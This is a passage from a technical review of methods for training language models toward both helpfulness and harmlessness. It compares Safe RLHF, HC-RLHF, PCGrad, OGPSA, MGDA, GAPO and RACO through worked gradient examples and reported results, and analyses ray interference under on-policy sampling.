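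Liang and colleagues don't isolate the effect of training separately for each goal. Their combined 8-billion-parameter model beat two DPO methods that train a single model for both goals, but those methods also differ in that they merge the two sets of labels into one ranking and involve less training in total. Human raters preferred the combined model far more often than two reinforcement learning methods for helpfulness, but slightly less often for harmlessness.

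### Separate networks on the same data

The choice of level limits what each analysis can establish about sharing.

| Level | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Which units affect the scores for both goals | Whether training for one goal makes the other worse |
| Attention head | Where gradients conflict and where updates do most damage | What happens in the rest of the network, or after the conflict moves |
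| Subspace | How few directions carry most of a gradient | Whether the directions come from the goal or from the wording of the data |
| Whole weight change | Whether two finished changes work together | Whether the goals would have interfered during joint training |

The most direct test of the effect of sharing parameters is to compare one network trained on both goals with two separate networks trained on one goal each. The data has to be fixed in advance, because networks learning from their own rollouts would soon be training on different responses, and the comparison would no longer isolate that effect.

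The reward models trained by Tanwar and Atanasova come close to this test, and the mixed model falls short by 1 to 6 points. Interference isn't the only possible cause, because the mixed model also has to infer which standard applies to each conversation, which a single-goal model doesn't. Tagging each conversation with the set it came from would remove this difference. Two networks also have twice as many weights as one, so researchers should also compare the tagged joint model with a larger joint model.

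If a shortfall remained, the researchers could train a new joint network to reproduce the scores of the two separate networks. If this worked, it would show that one set of weights can serve both goals and that ordinary joint training had not found those weights, as we would expect if gradients interfered. Developers who already train a single model to match several specialist models have much of what they need to run a version of this test on assistants.

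## Changing the update to reduce interference

When two gradients conflict, a developer can keep the data and change how the optimiser combines them. Some methods adjust a single number, and others replace the step. We can compare them on the two-weight model from earlier, where the helpfulness gradient is (3, 1) and the harmlessness gradient is (−1, 1). A step along their plain sum, (2, 2), raises helpfulness by 8 times the learning rate and leaves harmlessness unchanged.

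### A weighted sum of rewards

The smallest change is to score each response with a weighted sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, and then train as usual. If helpfulness has weight $w$, the step is

$$d = w\,g_h + (1-w)\,g_s$$

In the example, helpfulness changes by $12w - 2$ and harmlessness by $2 - 4w$, so both improve for any $w$ between 1/6 and 1/2. At $w = 1/3$, helpfulness rises by 2 and harmlessness by about 0.67. Choosing $w$ within that range means judging how much helpfulness a given gain in harmlessness is worth.

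A weighted sum adds almost no computation to a training run. Most of the extra computation goes into finding a good weight, because each candidate needs its own run. The weight also stays fixed while the gradients change, so a value that improves performance on both goals early in training may worsen it on one of them later. The weight means little without the scale of the scores, since doubling every harmlessness score has the same effect as doubling the harmlessness weight.

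### A constraint with a learned multiplier

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) changes the relative weight of helpfulness and harmlessness during training. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe and ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings trained a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores.

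A constraint needs a threshold, which comparisons alone can't supply. Dai and colleagues therefore added the safe and unsafe labels to the cost model's loss:

$$L_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair, and $s$ is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The added terms push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

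The policy then maximises average reward $J_R$ while keeping average cost $J_C$ at or below zero. Dai and colleagues turn this into a single problem with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier $\lambda$, which rises while average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Lowering cost means raising harmlessness, so the policy's step is $g_h + \lambda g_s$. In the example, helpfulness changes by $10 - 2\lambda$ and harmlessness by $2\lambda - 2$. While the policy is over the limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising. Harmlessness starts to improve once $\lambda$ passes 1, and helpfulness starts to fall if $\lambda$ passes 5. Once the policy is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls, so further harmlessness counts for less and less.

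Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant, for three rounds with this method, and human evaluators judged the resulting model more helpful and less harmful. They also report that adjusting the multiplier during training balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than using fixed weights.

*Safe RLHF* first states the cost constraint for every response, then relaxes it to the average because training can't enforce it on every response. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the policy still meets the constraint. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, later ran Safe RLHF on a model built on Mistral-7B. Its average cost was −1.83, well within the limit, but the cost model still classed 32% of its responses as harmful.

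Safe RLHF barely changed harmlessness in that experiment. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to satisfying the constraint, so the multiplier fell quickly. The starting model's average cost was −1.78, so it already met the limit of zero. A stricter limit would have continued to push the model toward harmlessness, so this experiment is a poor test of the method.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. It trains the policy under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Then it samples responses to the $m$ test prompts and computes an upper bound on the true average cost:

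$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs, $\delta$ is the chance of error the developer will accept, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy.

Suppose 1,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 3, and the developer accepts a 5% chance of error. The upper bound on the average cost is about −0.04, which is below the limit of zero, so the policy passes. With 500 responses and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is about +0.02, so the policy fails and the developer gets no policy.

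Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report that it produces safe policies with high probability and improves both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. The guarantee covers only the average score from a learned cost model, on prompts like those in the test set. If a policy gives a catastrophic answer to one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts would miss it about 90% of the time. They also dropped the extra terms from the cost model's loss and trained it on comparisons alone. A cost of zero then has no fixed meaning, so someone has to establish separately what cost counts as safe.

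### Removing the part of a gradient that conflicts

Projection changes the gradients themselves. The best-known rule is PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for networks that learn several tasks. When two gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad subtracts from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_h' = g_h - \frac{g_h\cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s, \qquad g_s' = g_s - \frac{g_s\cdot g_h}{\|g_h\|^2}\,g_h$$

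It then adds the results. When the inner product is zero or positive, it adds the original gradients.

In the example, $g_h'$ is (2, 2) and $g_s'$ is (−0.4, 1.2), which add up to (1.6, 3.2). When two objectives conflict, each gains $(1-\cos^2\varphi)\,\|g\|^2$, which is the $\|g\|^2$ it would gain if trained alone, reduced by the fraction $\cos^2\varphi$. Here that fraction is a fifth, so helpfulness gains 8 instead of 10 and harmlessness gains 1.6 instead of 2. PCGrad therefore favors the objective with the longer gradient, but a small enough step never makes the other worse.

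A developer can also project only one gradient. SafeGrad does this to keep a customer's data from undoing refusals. In the opposite direction, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect general ability from safety training. (They are not the team behind SAVeR².) Their method, OGPSA, computes gradients on small sets of general data and finds perpendicular unit vectors $U$ that span them. It then removes those directions from every safety gradient:

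$$\tilde g_s = g_s - U\,(U^\top g_s)$$

If only the helpfulness gradient is protected, the step in the example is (−0.4, 1.2), which improves harmlessness by 1.6 and leaves helpfulness unchanged. OGPSA is designed only to preserve general ability, which makes sense when safety training is a separate stage applied to a finished model.

Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA projects even when the gradients don't conflict. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (3, 1) and the harmlessness gradient is (1, 1). Following the harmlessness gradient would raise harmlessness by 2 and helpfulness by 4. After projection, the step is (−0.2, 0.6), which raises harmlessness by only 0.4 and leaves helpfulness unchanged.

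Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 10,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, the public dataset that grew out of Safe RLHF. They protected two directions, one from general instructions and one from data on truthfulness. The table shows results after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, and IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions. Higher scores are better throughout.

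| Model and training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen, ordinary training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen, with general data mixed in | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama, before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama, ordinary training | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
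| Llama, with general data mixed in | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama, OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

On Qwen, OGPSA recovered nearly all the lost ability to follow instructions, with little reduction in safety. On Llama, it recovered about 60% of the loss, but the WildChat score fell by 14 points.

The paper's headline figure, average gain, is less informative. With OGPSA, it rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. These figures match the published scores if average gain is the mean percentage change over ten benchmarks, a calculation that gives great influence to any benchmark with a low starting score. On one such benchmark, the short factual questions of SimpleQA, Qwen's accuracy was 3.3% before training, 0.5% after ordinary training and 3.0% with OGPSA. That 2.5-point difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement in Qwen's average gain.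 For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual benchmarks.

The main comparison doesn't include a weighted sum of two losses. The closest baseline is the row with general data, for which the team added 10,000 ordinary examples to the 10,000 safety examples. In the supervised stage alone, the mixture contained 25.2 million input tokens, compared with 4.0 million for the safety examples. General text outweighed safety text by about five to one, which may be why safety suffered so much. A smaller share of general text might have done better, so this baseline doesn't show how well a tuned mixture would perform. Sun and colleagues list stronger baselines with matched computing budgets as future work.

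Their smaller experiments, which used only DPO on Qwen, help explain how OGPSA works. Protecting only the direction from general instructions left SimpleQA at 1.9%, while protecting only the truthfulness direction brought it to 3.2% but lowered IFEval. The method protects little beyond what the reference data covers. When the team computed the directions once, instead of every five steps as usual, SimpleQA fell to 1.5%, no better than with ordinary DPO. The directions that matter for general ability evidently change during training.

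It is still unclear why removing two directions out of billions has such large effects. If a safety gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with a protected direction, projection removes only 0.25% of its squared length. Small conflicts can add up over many steps, but Sun and colleagues leave measuring gradient conflict to later work. In the DPO experiments on Qwen, projection also raised the StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6. Removing part of the safety gradient shouldn't speed up safety learning to first order, so OGPSA must also affect training in some other way.

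### A direction that improves both

Another approach is to look for a step that helps every objective. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), from 2012, takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

$$\min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\; \big\|\alpha\,g_h + (1-\alpha)\,g_s\big\|^2$$

If that vector isn't zero, a small step along it improves both objectives. If it is zero, no direction improves both to first order, and the policy is Pareto-stationary. Every policy on the Pareto front is Pareto-stationary, but a policy can be Pareto-stationary without being on the front.

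In the example, the minimum is at $\alpha = 1/4$, which gives (0, 1), so helpfulness and harmlessness both gain 1. MGDA always gives two conflicting objectives equal gains, however unequal their gradients are. Using it means treating equal progress as the goal, even if one objective has much more room to improve or could improve far more easily.

This makes MGDA very sensitive to short gradients. If the harmlessness gradient shrinks to (−0.1, 0.1), a tenth of its original length, each gain falls from 1 to about 0.015. Helpfulness nearly stops improving because the model has little left to learn about harmlessness.

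Li and colleagues designed GAPO to fix this. It divides each gradient by its length raised to the power $p$ before finding the shortest average. The gains are then proportional to $\|g\|^p$ instead of equal. With $p = 1$, the example's gains are 0.87 and 0.39, and with $p = 2$, their ratio is five to one.

With two objectives, GAPO with $p = 1$ adds the gradients after scaling them to equal length, because the shortest weighted average of two equally long vectors is their midpoint. With $p = 2$, GAPO gives (0.1, 0.2), which points the same way as PCGrad's (1.6, 3.2). The directions match whenever two gradients conflict, because both methods produce gains in proportion to the squared lengths of the gradients.

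Li and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-SFT, an assistant that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and trained it with PPO on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The harmlessness score below is the negative of the cost.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
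| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL (self-adjusting reward weights) | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

MGDA raised helpfulness by 5.0 and harmlessness by 4.2, close to the equal progress the theory predicts. GAPO beat it on both goals. The same models supplied the rewards and graded the results, so part of the gain could come from policies exploiting those models' errors. As a check, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the policies with the starting model on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 red-teaming prompts. GAPO with $p = 1$ again did well on both goals, and did far better than with $p = 2$.

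To save memory, Li and colleagues calculated the rule from the gradients of the model's last layer only. The guarantee that both objectives improve therefore covers only that layer, and a step that improves both there can still harm one overall.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues compared PPO on an ordinary weighted sum of rewards with P-GAPO, a variant that adds the equal-length gradients using weights the user chooses. They ran both methods with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO was mostly better at 0.4 and 0.6, while the weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Both did much better than averaging the parameters of two single-goal models.

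The same weight has different effects in the two methods. If the helpfulness gradient is twice as long as the harmlessness gradient, a helpfulness weight of 0.4 in P-GAPO gives the same update direction as a weight of 0.25 in an ordinary sum. Four points per method are too few to show whether one method reaches a better front or only better-placed points on the same front.

### Conflict-averse updates in preference training

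Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply a related idea to training on stored pairs. Their method, RACO, gives each objective its own DPO loss and starts from the weighted sum that the user asks for, $g_0 = w\,g_h + (1-w)\,g_s$. It then adjusts that step with a rule from 2021 called conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad). Among all steps within a certain distance of $g_0$, CAGrad takes the one whose smaller gain is largest:

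$$\max_d\; \min\big(g_h\cdot d,\; g_s\cdot d\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits how far the step can move from the user's choice. At $c = 0$ the rule is an ordinary weighted sum. The solution adds a correction of fixed length to $g_0$:

$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G}{\|G\|}, \qquad G = p\,g_h + (1-p)\,g_s$$

The optimiser solves a small problem to find $p$. In the example with equal weights, $g_0$ is (1, 1), which raises helpfulness by 4 and leaves harmlessness unchanged. With $c = 0.4$, the correction points along the harmlessness gradient and the step becomes (0.6, 1.4), which raises helpfulness by 3.2 and harmlessness by 0.8. The rule gives up some progress on the objective that is improving more to increase progress on the other, but only within the allowed distance.

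Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad could overcorrect when the user's weights were unequal, so they cap each objective's coefficient in $G$ at the weight the user gave it. When they weighted summary quality at 0.8, the uncapped rule put a large weight on the other objective, and capping that weight improved the results for both. The cap changes only the mix of gradients in the correction, because the rule then rescales $G$ to a fixed length. It has no effect when the correction consists of a single gradient, as in the example.

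In their safety experiments, Chen and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their baselines were DPO on a weighted sum of the losses and AMoPO, which also uses no reward model. GPT-5.1 compared the responses and gave priority to harmlessness. The table shows how often it preferred RACO to the weighted sum.

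| Weight on helpfulness | Qwen instruct | Qwen base | Gemma instruct | Gemma base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.9% | 57.8% | 47.6% | 57.8% |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 64.5% | 48.8% | 59.0% |
| 0.8 | 53.0% | 53.6% | 54.8% | 70.5% |

RACO won more than half the comparisons in ten of the twelve cells, and 57% on average. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. That would give each cell a standard error of about 5.5 points, so most cells are compatible with no difference. Overall, the results suggest a real but modest advantage. Separate judge models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and RACO had the better trade-off on those scores in all four models.

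Chen and colleagues ran the weighted sum at five weights, so they traced a front for it. They tried several values of $c$ for each model family and chose 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruct models, 0.7 for Gemma instruct and 0.8 for the base models. The weighted sum has no such setting, so a fairer comparison would give it as many extra runs, for example to tune the learning rate at each weight.

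### Whether a tuned weighted sum would do as well

The strongest reason to doubt these methods is earlier research on networks that learn several tasks. In separate 2022 papers, Kurin and colleagues and Xin and colleagues found that specialised optimisers did no better than a plain weighted sum of the task losses once the weighted sum was properly tuned. If they are right, earlier reports of an advantage reflect poorly tuned baselines.

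Every rule above produces a step that some weighted sum would also produce. For the example, the table gives the weight on helpfulness in that sum. It also gives the gains for steps of equal length, because the rules otherwise produce steps of very different sizes.

| Rule | Step | Equivalent weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness gain, equal length | Harmlessness gain, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
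| Plain sum | (2, 2) | 0.50 | 2.83 | 0 |
| PCGrad, or GAPO with $p = 2$ | (1.6, 3.2) | 0.38 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| RACO, equal weights, $c = 0.4$ | (0.6, 1.4) | 0.36 | 2.10 | 0.53 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | (0.12, 0.51) | 0.31 | 1.66 | 0.74 |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OGPSA | (−0.4, 1.2) | 0.17 | 0 | 1.26 |

For a single step, then, choosing a rule amounts to choosing a weight. The specialised rules can do better than a fixed weight only over a whole run, by changing the weight as the gradients change. This gives them an advantage when the gradients' lengths and the angles between them vary widely, although the rules may also react to noise. One fixed weight could do just as well if the lengths and angles stay fairly steady.

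Supporters of the specialised methods reply that maximising a weighted sum can't reach every point on some Pareto fronts. Suppose three policies have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None beats another on both goals. But at any weight, one of the first two has a weighted score of at least 5 and the third has only 4, so maximising the sum never selects the third.

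This argument is weaker for language models than for most networks, because a policy can randomise. One that behaves like the first policy half the time and like the second otherwise averages (5, 5), which beats the third policy's (4, 4). *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) points out that average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. The front over all possible policies therefore has no dents, though a particular network may be unable to represent the mixtures that fill them. Judging policies by average scores can still be a mistake, because a developer might prefer the (4, 4) policy if it gives careful partial answers and the mixture alternates between dangerous answers and flat refusals.

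The theory behind RACO doesn't support this reply either. Chen and colleagues prove that any point their method converges to is a critical point of the user's weighted loss, where an ordinary weighted sum would also stop. RACO can converge faster or to a different critical point, but it doesn't reach any part of the front that weighted sums can't. The proof also assumes exact gradients rather than noisy estimates from batches.

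Takakura and colleagues provide a useful comparison on a language model, though they did not test any rule for combining gradients. They trained Alpaca-7B for best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model writes several responses and a reward model picks one. Their method rewards the policy for varied responses, so that there is a good one to pick whether the user wants helpfulness or harmlessness. They compared it with GRPO on a weighted sum at several weights, keeping both at the same distance from the starting model. Their method did not beat the weighted sum with a single response per prompt, but it achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness with the best of four.

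They explain the first result by noting that standard training optimises the weighted sum directly. The specialised method did better only when the final selection rewarded something the weighted sum doesn't include. This is consistent with the 2022 findings but doesn't test them.

The existing experiments don't settle whether those findings hold for assistants. Gao and colleagues' 33-point gain in accuracy from projection shows that a plain sum can fail badly, but not that a tuned one would. Li and colleagues found that weighted rewards did better at two of four weights. A convincing replication would give each method the same total computing time, including the search for settings, and compare whole Pareto fronts over several random seeds. The supervised stage took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes with ordinary training, so the weighted sum should get about 1.6 runs for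 every run of OGPSA.

### What a better update cannot change

All these rules can at best remove interference on the way to the Pareto front. They can't move the front where the requests themselves set the goals against each other. In the wifi example, the helpfulness label favors the response that complies and the harmlessness label favors the one that declines. Let $s$ be the gap between the two responses' DPO scores and $q = \sigma(s)$ the resulting preference for complying. The two gradients are

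$$g_h = (1-q)\,\nabla s, \qquad g_s = -q\,\nabla s$$

They point in exactly opposite directions at every value of $q$, so any step that helps one goal harms the other. The rules respond differently:

- A weighted sum moves along $(w - q)\,\nabla s$ and settles at $q = w$. The developer's weight determines how strongly the model prefers to comply.
- RACO moves the same way but more slowly, by a factor of $1 - c$, and settles at the same point.
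- PCGrad removes both gradients entirely, and MGDA finds that the shortest average is zero. Neither moves at all, so the starting model's habits determine the answer.

When the two goals favor different responses in a pair, no rule can satisfy both, and rules that avoid harming either goal leave the choice to chance. Such pairs can be common. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, on summaries that should be both good and short, the better summary was the longer one in 60% of the pairs. On those pairs, a gain on one measure is an equal loss on the other, so any improvement in both has to come from the remaining 40%.

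The rules also need gradients to combine, and in reinforcement learning a response that the policy never samples contributes nothing to them. If a batch's harmlessness gradient is zero, PCGrad returns the helpfulness gradient unchanged, which does nothing to protect harmlessness. MGDA returns zero, which stops training on both goals. GAPO does worse when the gradient is tiny and mostly noise, because it scales the noise up until it has as much influence as a clear signal. Resampling and risk-averse objectives change which cases reach the update.

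## How interference and on-policy sampling combine

A policy learns nothing from a request if it never samples a good response to it, and none of the rules above can supply the missing gradient. Interference can make this worse, because training on other requests may make the good response even less likely. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed how the two effects reinforce each other, though it dealt with reinforcement learning in general, not language models.

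### Two contexts and one shared weight

Their smallest example is a contextual bandit, a task in which the policy receives a context, picks an action and immediately gets a reward. It has two contexts and two actions. The reward is 1 for action 1 in context 1 and for action 2 in context 2, and 0 otherwise. As an illustration that isn't in the original, context 1 can stand for a harmless request, context 2 for a harmful one, action 1 for answering and action 2 for refusing.

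The policy has three weights. The weight $\theta_1$ affects only harmless requests, $\theta_2$ affects only harmful ones, and $\theta_3$ is a shared bias towards answering. Write $J_1$ for the probability of answering a harmless request and $J_2$ for the probability of refusing a harmful one:

$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2 - \theta_3)$$

The slope of $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, so the gradients are

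$$\nabla J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,[1,\,0,\,1], \qquad \nabla J_2 = J_2(1-J_2)\,[0,\,1,\,-1]$$

The two gradients are both nonzero only in the last entry, where they have opposite signs. Dividing their inner product by the product of their lengths gives a cosine of −1/2 for any weights. The goals are still compatible, since a policy with large $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and no bias gets nearly every request right.

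Training follows the sum of the two gradients. Each success rate then grows at a speed equal to the inner product of its own gradient with that sum. Writing $u_k$ for $J_k(1-J_k)$,

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2u_1^2 - u_1u_2, \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2u_2^2 - u_1u_2$$

The first term in each equation is the objective's gain from its own gradient, and the second is its loss from the other objective's gradient. One unit of time is the number of steps over which the learning rates add up to 1, for example ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

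Suppose the policy answers half of the harmless requests but refuses only 5% of the harmful ones. Then $u_1$ is 0.25 and $u_2$ is 0.0475, so $J_1$ rises at a rate of about 0.113 while $J_2$ falls at about 0.007, even though $J_2$ needs to improve more.

In a numerical solution of the equations from this start, $J_1$ passes 0.9 after about 7 units of time. $J_2$ meanwhile falls to about 0.02. It doesn't get back to 0.05 until about time 46, and it reaches 0.5 at about time 61.

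### Winner-take-all regions and plateaus

A winner-take-all region is a set of parameter values at which following the summed gradient improves only one objective. In the bandit, only $J_1$ improves when $u_1 \ge 2u_2$. If both success rates are low, this means roughly that $J_1$ is at least twice $J_2$, which is a modest lead. Schaul and colleagues calculate that about 59% of starting points near zero lie in one of the two winner-take-all regions, if every direction from zero is equally likely.

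The delay comes from what happens once the first objective is nearly learned. Learning stops completely only when $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both zero, which happens at the four corners where each success rate is 0 or 1. To see what happens near the corner with $J_1 = 1$ and $J_2 = 0$, let $a = 1 - J_1$ and $b = J_2$, both small. The growth equations become approximately

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -2a^2 + ab, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 2b^2 - ab$$

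If $b$ is zero, $a$ shrinks and the policy moves towards the corner, but if $a$ is zero, $b$ grows and the policy moves away. The corner is therefore a saddle point, a stationary point that attracts along one direction and repels along another. The policy can eventually leave, but it moves slowly near the corner because its speed depends on the square of its distance from it.

The total $J_1 + J_2$ hardly changes between arriving and leaving, and this period is the plateau. In the example above, the total initially grows at 0.106 per unit of time, but at its slowest it grows at about 0.0012, roughly 1% of that. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it level off near one half and might well conclude that training had finished.

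A path can also reach a plateau from outside a winner-take-all region. When Schaul and colleagues started the bandit with a total success of 0.2, about half of the paths crossed a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower than it needed to be. Unequal starts were the most likely to lead to one.

### What on-policy sampling adds

The same bandit behaves very differently under supervised learning. Suppose a teacher supplies the right action in each context and training raises its log-probability. The shared bias is still there and the cosine is still −1/2. But the gradient of $\log J_k$ is the gradient of $J_k$ divided by $J_k$, so the growth of $J_2$ becomes

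$$\frac{dJ_2}{dt} = J_2(1-J_2)\big[2(1-J_2) - (1-J_1)\big]$$

At $J_1 = 0.5$ and $J_2 = 0.05$, this gives a growth rate of about +0.067 for $J_2$, compared with −0.007 under the on-policy update. $J_1$ also grows, but only at about 0.013, so supervised learning here improves the objective that is further behind more quickly.

Supervised updates still interfere. At $J_1 = 0.9$ and $J_2 = 0.1$, they lower $J_1$ at a rate of about 0.063. But the drop is in the objective that is already mostly learned, and it reverses because the gradient on $J_1$ grows as $J_1$ falls. Schaul and colleagues prove that the only stationary point is where both objectives are fully learned, and that the supervised objective has no plateaus.

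The two updates differ by a factor of the policy's current success, as in the earlier comparison of supervised and policy gradients. This dependence of learning speed on how well the policy already performs is called coupling.

The slowdown from coupling is clearest when the first objective is already complete ($J_1 = 1$) and no longer interferes. The table gives the time $J_2$ then needs to reach 0.5.

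| Starting value of $J_2$ | On-policy | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 4.0 |

Each tenfold drop in the starting success rate multiplies the on-policy time by eight or nine but adds only a little over one unit to the supervised time. Interference therefore slows an on-policy learner considerably, because it lowers the success rate that determines how long the learner must wait. In the worked case, the drop from 0.05 to about 0.02 more than doubles the time still needed after the first objective is complete.

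Schaul and colleagues extend the argument to any objectives whose gradients have the form

$$\nabla J_k(\theta) = f_k(J_k)\, v_k(\theta)$$

where $f_k$ depends only on how well the policy does on objective $k$ and $v_k$ is a direction in weight space. In the bandit, $f(J)$ is $J(1-J)$ for on-policy learning and $1-J$ for supervised learning. If $f_k(0) = 0$ for some objective, there is a saddle point where that objective is at zero and all the others are complete. For two objectives, there are also plateaus near it, as long as the directions $v_k$ change slowly there.

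With a negative cosine $\rho$ between the gradients, objective 2 stalls or loses ground whenever

$$f_2(J_2)\,\|v_2\| \le -\rho\, f_1(J_1)\,\|v_1\|$$

This is the earlier condition on the lengths of the two gradients. Coupling shrinks the left side towards zero as success becomes rarer, so even a slightly negative cosine creates a winner-take-all region when success is rare enough.

GRPO, which most of the language-model experiments use, often divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, this changes the factor from $J(1-J)$ to $\sqrt{J(1-J)}$. This weakens the coupling, but the factor is still zero when $J$ is zero. In the worked case, $J_2$ would still fall.

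### Removing one ingredient at a time

Schaul and colleagues tested the explanation by training the bandit in four ways, each starting from low success. With on-policy learning and shared weights, 20% of runs crossed an extremely flat plateau, where the total grew at 0.00001 or less. Giving each context its own network or its own weights removed the interference. Choosing actions uniformly at random instead of from the policy removed the coupling, and so did supervised learning. Any one of these changes eliminated ray interference.

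With separate weights, training on harmless requests could no longer push $J_2$ down, but $J_2$ would still grow at a rate proportional to $J_2^2$ when it is small. A response that the policy samples once in a thousand attempts would therefore still be slow to learn.

A small amount of off-policy data weakens the coupling considerably. If the learner picks a random action 10% of the time in the two-action bandit, $f(J)$ becomes $(0.9J + 0.05)(1-J)$, which is 0.05 at $J = 0$. At a success rate of 0.001, the updates are about 50 times as large as before. This won't transfer directly to a language model, because random actions would be random strings of tokens, which would almost never form a good answer. The off-policy data has to come from a source that already contains good responses.

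Adding objectives made the plateaus longer. With eight contexts and eight actions, learning typically hit its first plateau after about three objectives, then mastered the others one at a time. Each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons. The success rates of the last objectives have been falling the longest, so they are very low by the time learning on those objectives begins. Each step towards a new objective can also disturb the ones already learned, and further training on those then reverses the step, so only changes that don't affect the old objectives last.

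If developers can score each objective separately, they can check for ray interference by looking for an objective that stalls while others improve, then improves later. To confirm the diagnosis, Schaul and colleagues propose training a separate network for each objective on the same fixed data. If only the overall reward is available, the first sign is a plateau, which is easier to see in a single run because averaging over runs tends to smooth plateaus out. Developers can then enlarge or restructure the network to reduce interference, or hold the data fixed to reduce coupling. If the plateaus shrink, ray interference was the likely cause.

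They also note that many reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus, even on complex tasks. Learning one skill often helps with another, and common training techniques may already reduce interference. One possible remedy they list is to train a separate network for each objective and then distill the networks into one. Some developers now do something similar with specialist models.

### Easy and hard mathematics problems

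The best evidence from language models comes from mathematics, where a checker gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0. Qu and colleagues collected 256 hard problems, each of which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They trained the model with GRPO either on these problems alone or on a mix of these and easy problems that it solved about 30% of the time.

They also tested a remedy, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), which puts the opening of a correct solution into the prompt. The table shows how often the trained models solved the hard problems without that help. The first number is the percentage of single attempts that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

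| Training problems | Ordinary training | With guided copies of the hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% / 7.4% | – |
| Hard only | 13.6% / 32.9% | 15.5% / 42.5% |
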